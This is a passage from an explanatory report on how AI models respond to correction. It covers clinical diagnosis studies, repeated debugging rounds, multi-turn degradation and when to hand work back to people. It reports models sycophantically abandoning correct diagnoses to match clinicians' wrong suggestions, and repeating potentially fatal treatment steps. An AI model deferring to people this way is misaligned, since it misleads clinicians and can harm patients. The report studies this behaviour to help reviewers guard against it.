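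Lopez and colleagues kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs. On average across the variants, the share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. This drop somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because the 32.1% includes steps that appeared only once in 20 runs, and a doctor who asks once would see fewer of them. The filter also removed 20.5% of an expert's helpful steps. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B repeated about 30% of the potentially fatal steps so consistently that the filter let them through.

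A simpler remedy is to put a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's input. Lopez and colleagues tested this on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With misleading input, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis 65.1% of the time, down from 75.5%, and adding the statement closed that gap. The statement didn't reduce the benefit of expert input for any of the three models, so expressing doubt does little harm when the clinician is right.

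Telling the model that the clinician was inexperienced had similar effects. Neither remedy reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the potentially fatal steps. It repeated 40.7% of them at least once without a remedy, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one or both.

More reasoning also reduced the loss from misleading input for some models. GPT-5 lost 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, compared with 10.4 with reasoning turned off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such trend.

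### The same wrong diagnosis from a doctor and from a neighbour

In the misleading condition, the clinician's list merely lacked the right answer. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when someone names a specific wrong answer. It gave seven models 1,035 cases from medical examinations and dermatology collections, spreading the findings over several messages. After a model made its diagnosis, it received the same wrong suggestion either from "experienced clinicians" or from neighbours without medical training. The suggestion included no new findings, and the model could decline to give a diagnosis.

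Every model's accuracy fell after the clinicians' suggestion, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. GPT-5-mini changed 116 correct diagnoses to wrong ones and 43 to refusals to answer after the clinicians' suggestion, compared with 15 and five after the neighbours' suggestion. Of the 116 new wrong diagnoses, 87.9% matched the one the clinicians had suggested.

The two versions in the main experiment differed in more than the source of the suggestion. When Fang and colleagues kept all the other wording and the earlier conversation identical, GPT-5-mini scored 64.9% after the clinicians' suggestion and 71.8% after the neighbours'. This seven-point gap is about half the one in the main experiment, so the clinicians' status explains only part of the original gap.

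On questions from the MedQA examination set, the gap was larger for the four medically trained models (20.2 to 37.7 points) than for the three general ones (4.5 to 14.5 points). The models already had all the findings and abandoned correct answers without learning anything new about the patient, although it is reasonable in general to give a doctor more weight than a neighbour, since the doctor is more often right.

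Support for the right answer had the opposite effect. Fang and colleagues described panels of five clinicians who were split between the correct diagnosis and the wrong one. Accuracy rose with every additional vote for the correct diagnosis, in all seven models. They then ran a more controlled version with three models:

| Advice | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | Med42-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong diagnosis | 59.4% | 41.9% | 9.8% |
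| Both diagnoses, no votes | 82.9% | 49.9% | 66.1% |
| 1 of 5 for the correct one | 62.4% | 43.4% | 20.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 45.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 83.2% | 49.9% | 83.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 90.0% | 55.7% | 91.6% |

When given both diagnoses without any votes, GPT-5-mini scored above the roughly 76% it reached in a separate run without advice, probably because recognising a correct diagnosis is easier than producing one. Adding a four-to-one majority for the wrong diagnosis removed most of this gain. Someone torn between two diagnoses should therefore name both and leave out how many colleagues favour each.

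If colleagues' views must be included, quoting them separately may help. Qwen3.8-27B scored 46.0% when a summary reported one vote in five for the correct diagnosis, and 63.8% when each clinician's opinion appeared as its own statement. The format made almost no difference for GPT-5-mini.

The absolute scores in ROUNDS are probably too high, because GPT-5-mini judged many of the answers and two resident physicians confirmed only 68.7% of a sample of the matches it had accepted. This should affect the comparisons between kinds of advice less. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Lopez and colleagues tested a leading model of late 2026, which is a bigger limitation. In a trial on 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also followed the votes, and its accuracy rose from 62% with one vote for the correct diagnosis to 96% with four.

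### Who should correct whom

Whether a model should accept a person's correction depends on how often the person is right when the two disagree. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

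*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. The physician or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. Another model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A four counts as correct because a diagnosis that close would leave treatment largely the same. In MAI-DxO, one model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

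If the system and the physicians made their errors independently, exactly one of them would be right in about 59% of the very hard cases. The physician would be right in only about a tenth of those. For the emergency cases, the physician's share would be 18%, close to the 20 in 100 in the invented disagreements above. At that rate, a model that accepts every correction loses most of its right answers. The physician's true share could be even lower, because cases the system gets wrong are probably hard for physicians too.

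These figures compare the model and the physicians working alone, so they don't show what happens when one reviews the other. The physicians were also not the ones who would normally handle the hardest cases; 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report for a Korean news site, relays an objection from TechCrunch that specialists or teams do this work in real hospitals. Neither side could examine a real patient in the simulation, whereas a doctor at the bedside may know something that never reached the model.

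Sometimes the model finds something the doctors have overlooked. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model partly on real emergency cases, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient with a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The model correctly picked this out of the medical records as the likely explanation. A doctor can check a suggestion like this against the record rather than trust the model.

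On this evidence, a generalist who disagrees with a strong model about a hard case should look for another finding before trying to correct the model.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a consultation in which Google's AMIE system interviews the patient and writes a clinical note, but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. A primary care physician later reviews the material on a screen called the clinician cockpit and must authorise any decision.

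This order keeps the physician's opinion out of the model's first assessment, but that assessment can still sway the physician. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate. A reviewing physician can reduce this risk by reading the patient's answers and noting a first impression before looking at the model's assessment.

### Faults in machines

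Engineers who diagnose machines have a similar problem. Westermo, a Swedish network equipment maker, tests its devices every night. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be the product, the test software or the test environment. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) built GPT-5.4 agents that collect the relevant logs and write a report on the probable cause. Six Westermo practitioners rated reports on two real failures and then discussed them for about 80 minutes.

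Their ratings varied widely, but they repeatedly named the evidence section as one of the most valuable parts of the reports. Its log entries gave them a place to start even when they rejected the diagnosis. They expected the reports to be more useful for unfamiliar failures than for simple ones, which an experienced engineer can diagnose without help.

They also worried about plausible but wrong conclusions. If the agent describes part of a system as normal, one participant said, "then you might not even think about looking there". The stated confidence helped little because nobody had checked how often reports with a given confidence were right. Some reports gave wrong times for log entries, which made the evidence hard to find.

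Running the agent again does not solve the problem, because repeated reports can agree on the same wrong cause, as Jansson and colleagues point out. They generated 30 reports for each failure with each of two designs and measured how many reached the same conclusion. The majority filter that Lopez and colleagues tested has the same weakness. It removes advice that appears occasionally but keeps any mistake the model makes most of the time.

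The Westermo study shows which parts of a report engineers found useful. It can't show that the agent was accurate or saved work, because it had no independently confirmed diagnoses and did not time engineers working without the reports.

One way to get more checkable evidence is to ask the model how the fault spread. An engineer who can't verify a diagnosis as a whole can still check each step from the original fault to the alerts against the logs. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) required six open-weight models to give both the fault and this path in 48,000 simulated runs, and identified 16 common kinds of reasoning failure.

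### A procedure for disagreeing with a diagnosis

Suppose a model reads a patient's record and puts bacterial pneumonia at the top of its list. The doctor suspects Valley fever, a fungal infection that people can catch in the deserts of Arizona, and writes:

> I think this is Valley fever. Please reconsider.

A model like GPT-4o will probably agree whether or not the doctor is right, so its agreement is worth very little. This comment is more informative:

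> The patient came back from Arizona two weeks ago, and five days of antibiotics have not helped. Please update your list and say which findings changed it.

If Valley fever now moves up the list, the model has reached the doctor's suspicion without hearing it. A workable order is:

1. Ask the model for a ranked list with the evidence for each diagnosis, and save it before giving any opinion. The doctor should write down a list too, before reading the model's. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer first when a model gives way easily.
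2. Add findings that the model did not have, such as the trip to Arizona, without interpreting them. Neither Lopez and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues compared new findings with opinions, so this step is an inference from how readily models accept opinions alone.
3. Give the opinion last, name the main alternative and admit any doubt. For example, "It could be Valley fever or bacterial pneumonia, and I am not confident in either. What would tell them apart?"
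4. Compare the new answer with the saved one. If it changed after a new finding, check whether the finding really supports the change. If it changed after the opinion alone, don't count the agreement as confirmation. In this case the doctor can order a blood test for antibodies to the fungus, which will be more informative than another round of discussion.

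## Why later rounds gain less and some failures never yield

In most of the experiments on code and configurations, each correction round solved a smaller share of the remaining failures than the round before. This may be because easy cases are solved early, leaving mostly hard ones for later rounds. Failed attempts may also make the next attempt worse, in which case clearing the conversation should help. Both effects would produce a similar decline from round to round.

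### Easy cases leave first

Suppose that failing cases come in several types. Type i makes up a share wᵢ of the cases, and each round solves a case of that type with a fixed chance pᵢ, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The chance that such a case is still failing after k rounds is (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so cumulative success is:

S(k) = 1 − Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

In an invented set of 100 failed cases, 60 are easy, with a 0.7 chance of success in each round. Another 30 are hard, with a 0.2 chance, and the model can't solve the last 10 at all. On average, five rounds go like this:

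| Round | Easy cases still failing | Hard cases still failing | Impossible cases | Per-round success rate | Cumulative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 18 | 24 | 10 | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 19.2 | 10 | 22.0% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 15.4 | 10 | 15.6% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 10 | 12.3% | 80.0% |

The success rate falls by about three quarters, not because the model gets worse but because fewer of the remaining failures are easy cases. Easy cases make up 60% of the failures in round 1 and only 2% in round 5. A hard case has the same chance of being fixed in both rounds.

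The size of each drop depends on how much the cases differ in their chance of success. If m is the average chance among the cases still failing and V is the variance of those chances, the next round's success rate is m − V/(1 − m). In round 1, m is 0.48 and V is 0.0756, so the rate drops by 0.0756/0.52, or 14.5 percentage points. V is zero only if every case has the same chance, so any mixture of easy and hard cases makes the rate fall.

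Cumulative success cannot exceed 90% here, and it approaches that ceiling slowly. After five rounds, about ten of the 20 remaining cases are still solvable, even though the curve looks nearly flat. It takes 16 rounds to come within one case of the ceiling.

### Five runs of the same 86 incidents

Independent attempts show this effect on real tasks, because they share no conversation in which failures could build up. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a team of agents five times on 86 incident tasks, with no feedback between runs. The tasks come from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that puts faults into small online applications, such as a hotel booking site. The agents used Qwen3-14B, a small 2025 model, and had to detect a fault, locate it, classify its cause or repair it.

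The agents solved 14 tasks every time, 43 some of the time and 29 never. Averaging over every possible order of the five runs gives these success rates:

| Attempt | Failing beforehand | Newly solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 33.2 | 39% |
| 2 | 52.8 | 10.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 42.3 | 6.1 | 14% |
| 4 | 36.2 | 4.2 | 12% |
| 5 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 9% |

The rate falls by about three quarters, as in the invented example. Earlier failures can't have caused this, since every run started from scratch.

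Yang and colleagues report a bigger jump between one run and two, from 31.4% to 51.2%. They counted the runs in the order they happened, and the first was the worst of the five. Averaged over all orders, the rise is from 38.6% to 50.8%.

On half of the tasks, the agents succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so those failures were bad luck. Five failures out of five are harder to interpret. Agents with a 20% chance of solving a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and five failures are strong evidence only against chances above roughly 45%. The agents still solved three new tasks on average in the fifth run, so they would probably have solved two or three more in a sixth.

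Yang and colleagues' detailed results contradict their description of the 29 unsolved tasks as stable gaps in capability that persisted in every configuration they tried. After they trained the model on 23 other tasks, it located at least two faults that it had missed in all five earlier runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a different agent, completed 10 of the 13 repair tasks in one run. The Qwen agents had completed only six of the 13 in five runs, so Claude completed at least four of the seven that they never did.

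They also read too much into the repair totals. Each run had exactly three successful repairs, which they take as a sign that the failures were not random. But six different repairs succeeded at least once across the runs, so the same three did not succeed every time.

In a further test, a trained model wrote corrected plans for 37 tasks that Sonnet had failed. With these plans, the Qwen agents' average success per run rose from 24.9% to 29.7%, but the number of tasks they solved at least once in five runs fell from 20 to 18. The plans seem to have helped the agents succeed more reliably on tasks they could already sometimes solve, but not to solve new ones. Some of the plans may have been wrong, so a good human comment might help more.

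### A decay curve and a fresh start

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the decline in debugging with an exponential formula:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

Effectiveness after t debugging attempts is E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decay. It has dropped by θ percent after ln(100/(100 − θ))/λ attempts, and the cut-off is that number rounded up to a whole number. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, a 2024 model, λ is 0.97, so effectiveness halves after 0.7 attempts and falls by 80% after 1.7. The cut-offs are therefore one and two attempts.

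The formula was fitted to 18 models on HumanEval and accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the data (an R² of 0.9 or more) for 13 of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all 164 problems so quickly that there were too few points to fit.

They conclude that most models "lose 60-80% of their debugging capability" within two or three attempts, but the fit doesn't show this. An exponential curve with a λ of about 0.37 also fits the per-round rates in the invented example, with an R² above 0.99, even though the model in that example loses no capability. Telling the two explanations apart requires changing the history while keeping the cases the same.

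Adnan and Kuhn tested a fresh start by clearing the conversation at the cut-off and giving the model only the original problem, while keeping the total at six attempts. If every problem had a fixed chance of success, restarting would make no difference on average. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | One continuous conversation | Fresh start at the 50% cut-off | Fresh start at the 80% cut-off |
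|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 failed 46 problems on its first attempt. Five more attempts solved 20 of them in a continuous conversation and 33 with a fresh start after the first correction, assuming both runs began with the same first attempts. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the smallest differences in the table are only one problem and are not meaningful.

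So the conversation history hurt some of these models. Because a fresh start also discards useful error messages, it measures only the net effect, and a result of zero could hide harm that the feedback offset. It can't show whether the failed code, the error messages or the length of the conversation caused the harm. All nine models are also fairly small, and HumanEval problems are short.

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* that whether a program is correct depends only on the problem, so earlier failures need not stop an ideal model from writing the right program next. They trained small Llama models to produce the best-rated program found for each problem after every failed attempt. With up to three attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 58.9% to 62.3% on MBPP but fell from 60.4%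 to 57.9% on HumanEval.

### What long conversations do to a model

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In a word problem, the user might first ask how long someone needs to make enough snowballs, then give the number of snowballs and the melting rate in later messages.

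Across six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when models received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it complete. Models kept about 95% of their performance when all the pieces arrived in one message, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The models' best results fell by only 16%, while the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. They tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers.

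Repeating the information at the end undid only part of the damage. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the pieces arrived one at a time, 76.6% when a final message restated them all, and 90.9% when a new conversation began with all of them. The model had the same information in the last two cases, so the 14-point gap between them is a fairly direct measure of how much the earlier conversation lowered the score.

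Adding a missing requirement isn't the same as correcting a mistake, though. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated three things a user can do: reveal a new detail, revise an earlier one, or switch to a related task. Each conversation ended with the original task, so the usual checker could score the result. These are GPT-5.5's scores, in percent:

| Task | Complete request | Two new details | Two revised details | Two switches | All six changes |
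|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80 | 76 | 77 | 65 | 71 |
| Web search | 65 | 46 | 61 | 62 | 57 |
| Software issues | 86 | 80 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

Revising a detail is the closest of these to a correction. It lowered scores by two to four points on three of the tasks and raised them by four points on software issues (just two of the 50 issues). With all six changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only one software issue fewer than with a complete request. GPT-5.1 solved none, largely because it used up its allowed tool calls.

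After a switch, even perfect reminders of the user's current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries only from 65% to 75%, short of 80%. The effect also varies between models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering and found that at least one model kept nearly all its performance over several turns.

The damage can also be in the code. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn conversations with growing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. Clearing the conversation would not help if the model then continued from the broken code.

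A score that falls from turn to turn is not enough to show harm, however. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score was 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the next. The follow-ups are different questions and may be harder.

### Ten rounds of feedback from a model that knew the answer

A fresh start removes the history, but a model may also fail to use good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with feedback based on more information than most human reviewers could have. Whenever a model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full solution. It was not supposed to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it did. The first model then tried again with the whole exchange in view, for up to ten rounds.

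The experiment covered nine sets of questions on mathematics, science, general knowledge and multiplication, but no programming. It tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking).

Most of the gain came in the first two to four rounds. Detailed comments clearly helped. With them, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 46.7% when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But every model levelled off below its target, the score it would have reached by making full use of the feedback. On AIME, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below that target.

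On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options, even after feedback that these were wrong. With four options, a model that eliminated each rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt, even without understanding the question.

Jiang and colleagues then had o4-mini classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after the last round. The labels from o4-mini agreed with human annotators' labels 96% of the time.

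| Questions | Extended thinking | Feedback resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | No | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Yes | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | No | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Yes | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | No | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | No | 100% | 0% | 0% |
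| AIME 2024 | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these percentages probably rest on very few errors. The 85.7% on GPQA, for instance, fits six errors out of seven.

The label "feedback resistance" is also too broad. The instructions to o4-mini defined it as failing to incorporate feedback properly, which includes cases where a model understands a comment but can't carry it out. In one set of questions, the models had to multiply numbers in base 16. No model got more than 20% right, even though the feedback gave all the intermediate products and left out only the final addition. These failures look more like a lack of ability than resistance.

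The published example of resistance is also doubtful. Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, and repeated the answer after it was told in a comment to think about the earliest crop. But wheat is a defensible answer, since histories of the period often start with Norman Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so the answer key may be wrong. The range of 62.8% to 100% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of remaining errors caused by resistance.

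Jiang and colleagues looked for causes of these failures but found none. Neither a model's confidence in its first answer nor the subject's popularity on Wikipedia predicted how much the model would improve. Errors in longer calculations were no harder to correct, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The tests covered only a few models and question sets, so the paper's wording, "ruled out", is a little strong.

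Different models got stuck on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, all three models failed only two. The chance pᵢ in the formula above therefore depends on both the case and the model, and a case that is impossible for one model may be easy for another.

Making the models' answers more random in each round barely improved scores. Generating 25 answers per round and discarding those already rejected worked better, but scores still fell short of the target. On a four-option question, this method can keep failing only if all 25 answers repeat rejected options.

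These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages should not be applied to GPT-6 or its rivals. Resistance may also be less common in programming, where feedback can point to a particular line. In *ELABORATION*, even GPT-4 Turbo fixed most errors that students described accurately. But late-2026 models still fail for lack of ability, as GPT-6-Sol did when it identified a defect but could not repair it.

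### How to recognise what is causing a failure

If a case fails in some independent attempts and passes in others, the model can solve it and the failures were probably due to chance. When a case keeps failing, the record of attempts often points to one of five causes.

| Cause | What the attempts look like | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model guesses a different name, value or command each time | The case passes once someone supplies the fact |
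| Ambiguous request | The artefact is valid but the user rejects it, or independent attempts interpret the request differently | The user's answer to one question settles the matter |
| Feedback resistance | The same mistake returns after a comment that described it correctly | The model succeeds when the comment is part of a new request |
| Lack of ability | The model can restate the comment, but its repairs keep failing | New attempts fail even with the method spelled out, while a stronger model or a person succeeds |
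| Faulty checker | Artefacts that look right keep failing, often at the same check for several models | A known correct artefact fails too |

Missing knowledge and lack of ability are easy to confuse. The Qwen agents never completed some AIOpsLab repairs that required specialist commands, such as those for restoring access to a MongoDB database. An engineer could test for missing knowledge by supplying the command. If the agents still fail, they lack more than the command. The small model that kept inventing Terraform properties more clearly lacked knowledge, because access to the documentation fixed many of its failures.

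A failure can seem to resist correction when the request is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks for a script that removes duplicate customer records. One version keeps each customer's oldest record, but the user wanted the newest. The user replies that the result is still wrong without saying which record to keep, so the model changes how it matches names, which was never the problem.

To distinguish resistance from a lack of ability, someone can put the correct comment into a new request without the failed attempts. If the model succeeds, the earlier attempts were hindering it. If it fails, the person can give it an intermediate result, as in the base-16 questions. A model that still can't finish probably can't do the remaining step.

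A faulty checker can also hide failures by letting wrong artefacts pass. Adnan and Kuhn cite work in which stricter tests for HumanEval lowered models' scores by about 20% to 30%. Programs that pass only the weaker tests count as solved, so they are missing from the remaining failures.

The published counts for Bian Que's one unsolved event don't include the attempts themselves, so its cause could be any of the five.

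The comment may also be wrong. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a homeowner had missed two insurance payments before a fire, and the task was to find the best argument that the insurer still had to pay. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer when it wrote the feedback, but its comment led the model away from that answer by suggesting that the insurer's duty depended on the payments. On MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, poor feedback accounted for a quarter to almost a third of the remaining errors. A person who doesn't have the answer will probably make such mistakes more often, so it makes sense to recheck the comment before concluding that the model is ignoring it.

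## When to stop correcting and what to do instead

If the model is unlikely to act successfully on a comment, even an accurate one, the person may do better to stop correcting and do the work by hand. The timing of this handover depends on how likely another round is to succeed, how long that round would take, and how long the job would take without the model.

### A rule for the next round

Suppose another round costs c minutes of human time, including reading the failed artefact, writing the comment and checking the revision. The round succeeds with chance p, and doing the job by hand takes H minutes. Handing over now costs H. Trying one more round first costs c for certain, plus H if the round fails, which averages c + (1 − p)H. The extra round is worth trying when

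c + (1 − p)H < H, or p > c/H

Only future minutes count. An hour already spent on comments is no reason to write another.

If each round takes 15 minutes and the job takes two hours by hand, a round must succeed more than 12.5% of the time (15/120) to save time on average. In the invented mixture of easy, hard and impossible cases, the success rates for rounds one to five were 48.0%, 33.5%, 22.0%, 15.6% and 12.3%, so the fourth round saves time and the fifth does not. With 30-minute rounds, the threshold rises to 25% and only the first two rounds save time. The table shows the average human time per failed case when a person takes over after a given number of rounds.

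| Rounds before handover | Cases left to do by hand | Minutes per case, 15-minute rounds | Minutes per case, 30-minute rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 52% | 77 | 92 |
| 2 | 35% | 64 | 87 |
| 3 | 27% | 60 | 88 |
| 4 | 23% | 59 | 91 |
| 5 | 20% | 59 | 95 |
| 10 | 13% | 64 | 112 |

With 15-minute rounds, the shortest total time is 59 minutes, about half the time the job takes by hand. This includes 32 minutes of correction and 27 minutes of finishing the cases that still fail.

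The rule considers only the next round, which is safe as long as success rates keep falling. Suppose instead that the first comment asks the model to add logging, which fixes the fault only 10% of the time, and the second uses the log and works 40% of the time. Following the rule would mean stopping before the first comment, although the two rounds together would cut the average time from 120 minutes to 93. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a weak model that can pass its task to a stronger one. In its simulations, the one-step threshold differed from the optimal one, and the method failed when the weak model's estimates of its own chances of success were wrong.

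The rule also assumes a reliable checker. If the checker passes some wrong artefacts, the measured success rate is too high and the rule leads to too many rounds. Someone else also has to deal with the missed mistakes later.

Finally, it assumes that the draft neither helps nor hinders the person who takes over. A half-finished draft that cuts the remaining work to 60 minutes raises the threshold to 25%, so handover should come earlier. A failed round can also change how long the job takes. If it rules out a suspected cause and saves the person ten minutes, a 15-minute round with a 10% chance of success is worth trying after all, but if it leaves changes that take ten minutes to undo, even a 15% chance is too low.

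### Are caps of two or three rounds arbitrary?

Adnan and Kuhn call fixed limits on repair rounds arbitrary, and their review of existing tools supports this. One tool allowed ten attempts, although successes usually came within three, and another allowed 25. A third made 20 attempts, but the last 15 added only 2.4% in total.

But their own cut-offs, at a 50% or 80% loss of effectiveness, are arbitrary too, because they ignore how long a round takes. A model whose success rate drops from 60% to 30% has lost half its effectiveness, yet a 30% chance easily justifies a 15-minute comment on a two-hour job. If a model starts at 10%, even the first round isn't worth the time, although its effectiveness hasn't dropped yet.

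A cap on retries is easier to defend if someone has measured the gains first. Chauhan limited cloud configuration repairs to two retries because preliminary runs showed little benefit from more.

A cap of two or three rounds may do little harm even if it is chosen without measurement. In the table above, stopping after two or three rounds takes at most five minutes longer than the best choice, whether a round takes 15 minutes or 30. Finding the exact best cap would also take a lot of data. Of 100 failed cases, only about 23 reach the fifth round. If that round solves three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 3% to 34%, which is too wide to show whether the rate is above 12.5%.

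Fixed caps work badly when rounds take very little of someone's time or the job is very short. An automatic round that needs a few seconds of attention has a threshold close to zero, so ten rounds may be reasonable. If the job takes only 20 minutes by hand, the threshold for a 15-minute comment is 75%, so even a first round with a 48% chance isn't worth it. For human comments on jobs of an hour or more, three rounds is a sensible cap until the team has recorded its own success rates.

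### OpenAI's estimates for whole jobs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied similar arithmetic to professional work. It collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, then had others in the same occupations compare the models' results with a human expert's. On 220 of these tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a result.

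In their model of assisted work, an expert gets a draft from the AI system, reviews it, and does the whole job by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the AI system takes, R is the review time, and w is the share of drafts that reviewers rated better than the human version. For GPT-5 this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. The last column of the table allows the expert to keep requesting new drafts until one is good enough.

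| Model | Drafts rated better than the expert's | Speed with one draft | Speed with repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Generating and reviewing a draft takes 27% to 28% as long as doing the job without the model, so a model has to succeed at least that often to save time. GPT-4o succeeds far less often than that, and o4-mini only slightly more often. If the time spent on review and repairs were left out, GPT-5 would look 90 times as fast as a person.

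The figures for repeated drafts assume that every new draft has the same chance of success, which is probably too optimistic. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and never on the rest, a second draft would always waste review time. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues note that an expert would improve the request after a failure and review faster with practice. Their review times may also be too long for this purpose, because they come from graders who were comparing results against one another.

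The most important assumption is that every rejected draft has to be redone from scratch. When other experts looked at GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore recalculates GPT-5's speedup for a range of repair times. The speedup is 1.12 if repairing a draft takes as long as the original job, about 1.7 if it takes half as long, and 3.56 if it takes no time. The upper limit does not depend on the model's quality, because the expert has to review every draft, good or bad.

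Newer estimates use recorded times. In *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), experts who used AI on the same 220 tasks spent about 23% less time on average than experts who worked alone, a speedup of 1.3 times. The recorded time includes prompting, waiting, review and correction. Quality also seems to have improved, since the open-weight model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts' work only about half as often as it did the unaided experts' work. However, a small Gemini model judged the work, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

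Results for programmers vary more. As Lijo recounts, the research organisation METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a follow-up late that year, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, but there were only nine, and METR warned about selection effects.

### Alternatives to another comment

Besides commenting again or handing over, a reviewer can use the record of failed attempts to help identify the cause of a failure and decide what to try next.

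| Symptom | What to try | Human time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same faulty version comes back, or old faults return | A fresh start, with the correct comment in the new request | A minute or two |
| Some independent attempts pass | Several more attempts, if a program can identify a correct one | Almost none |
| The model keeps guessing at a value, or the result works but isn't what the user wanted | The missing fact | However long it takes to find the fact |
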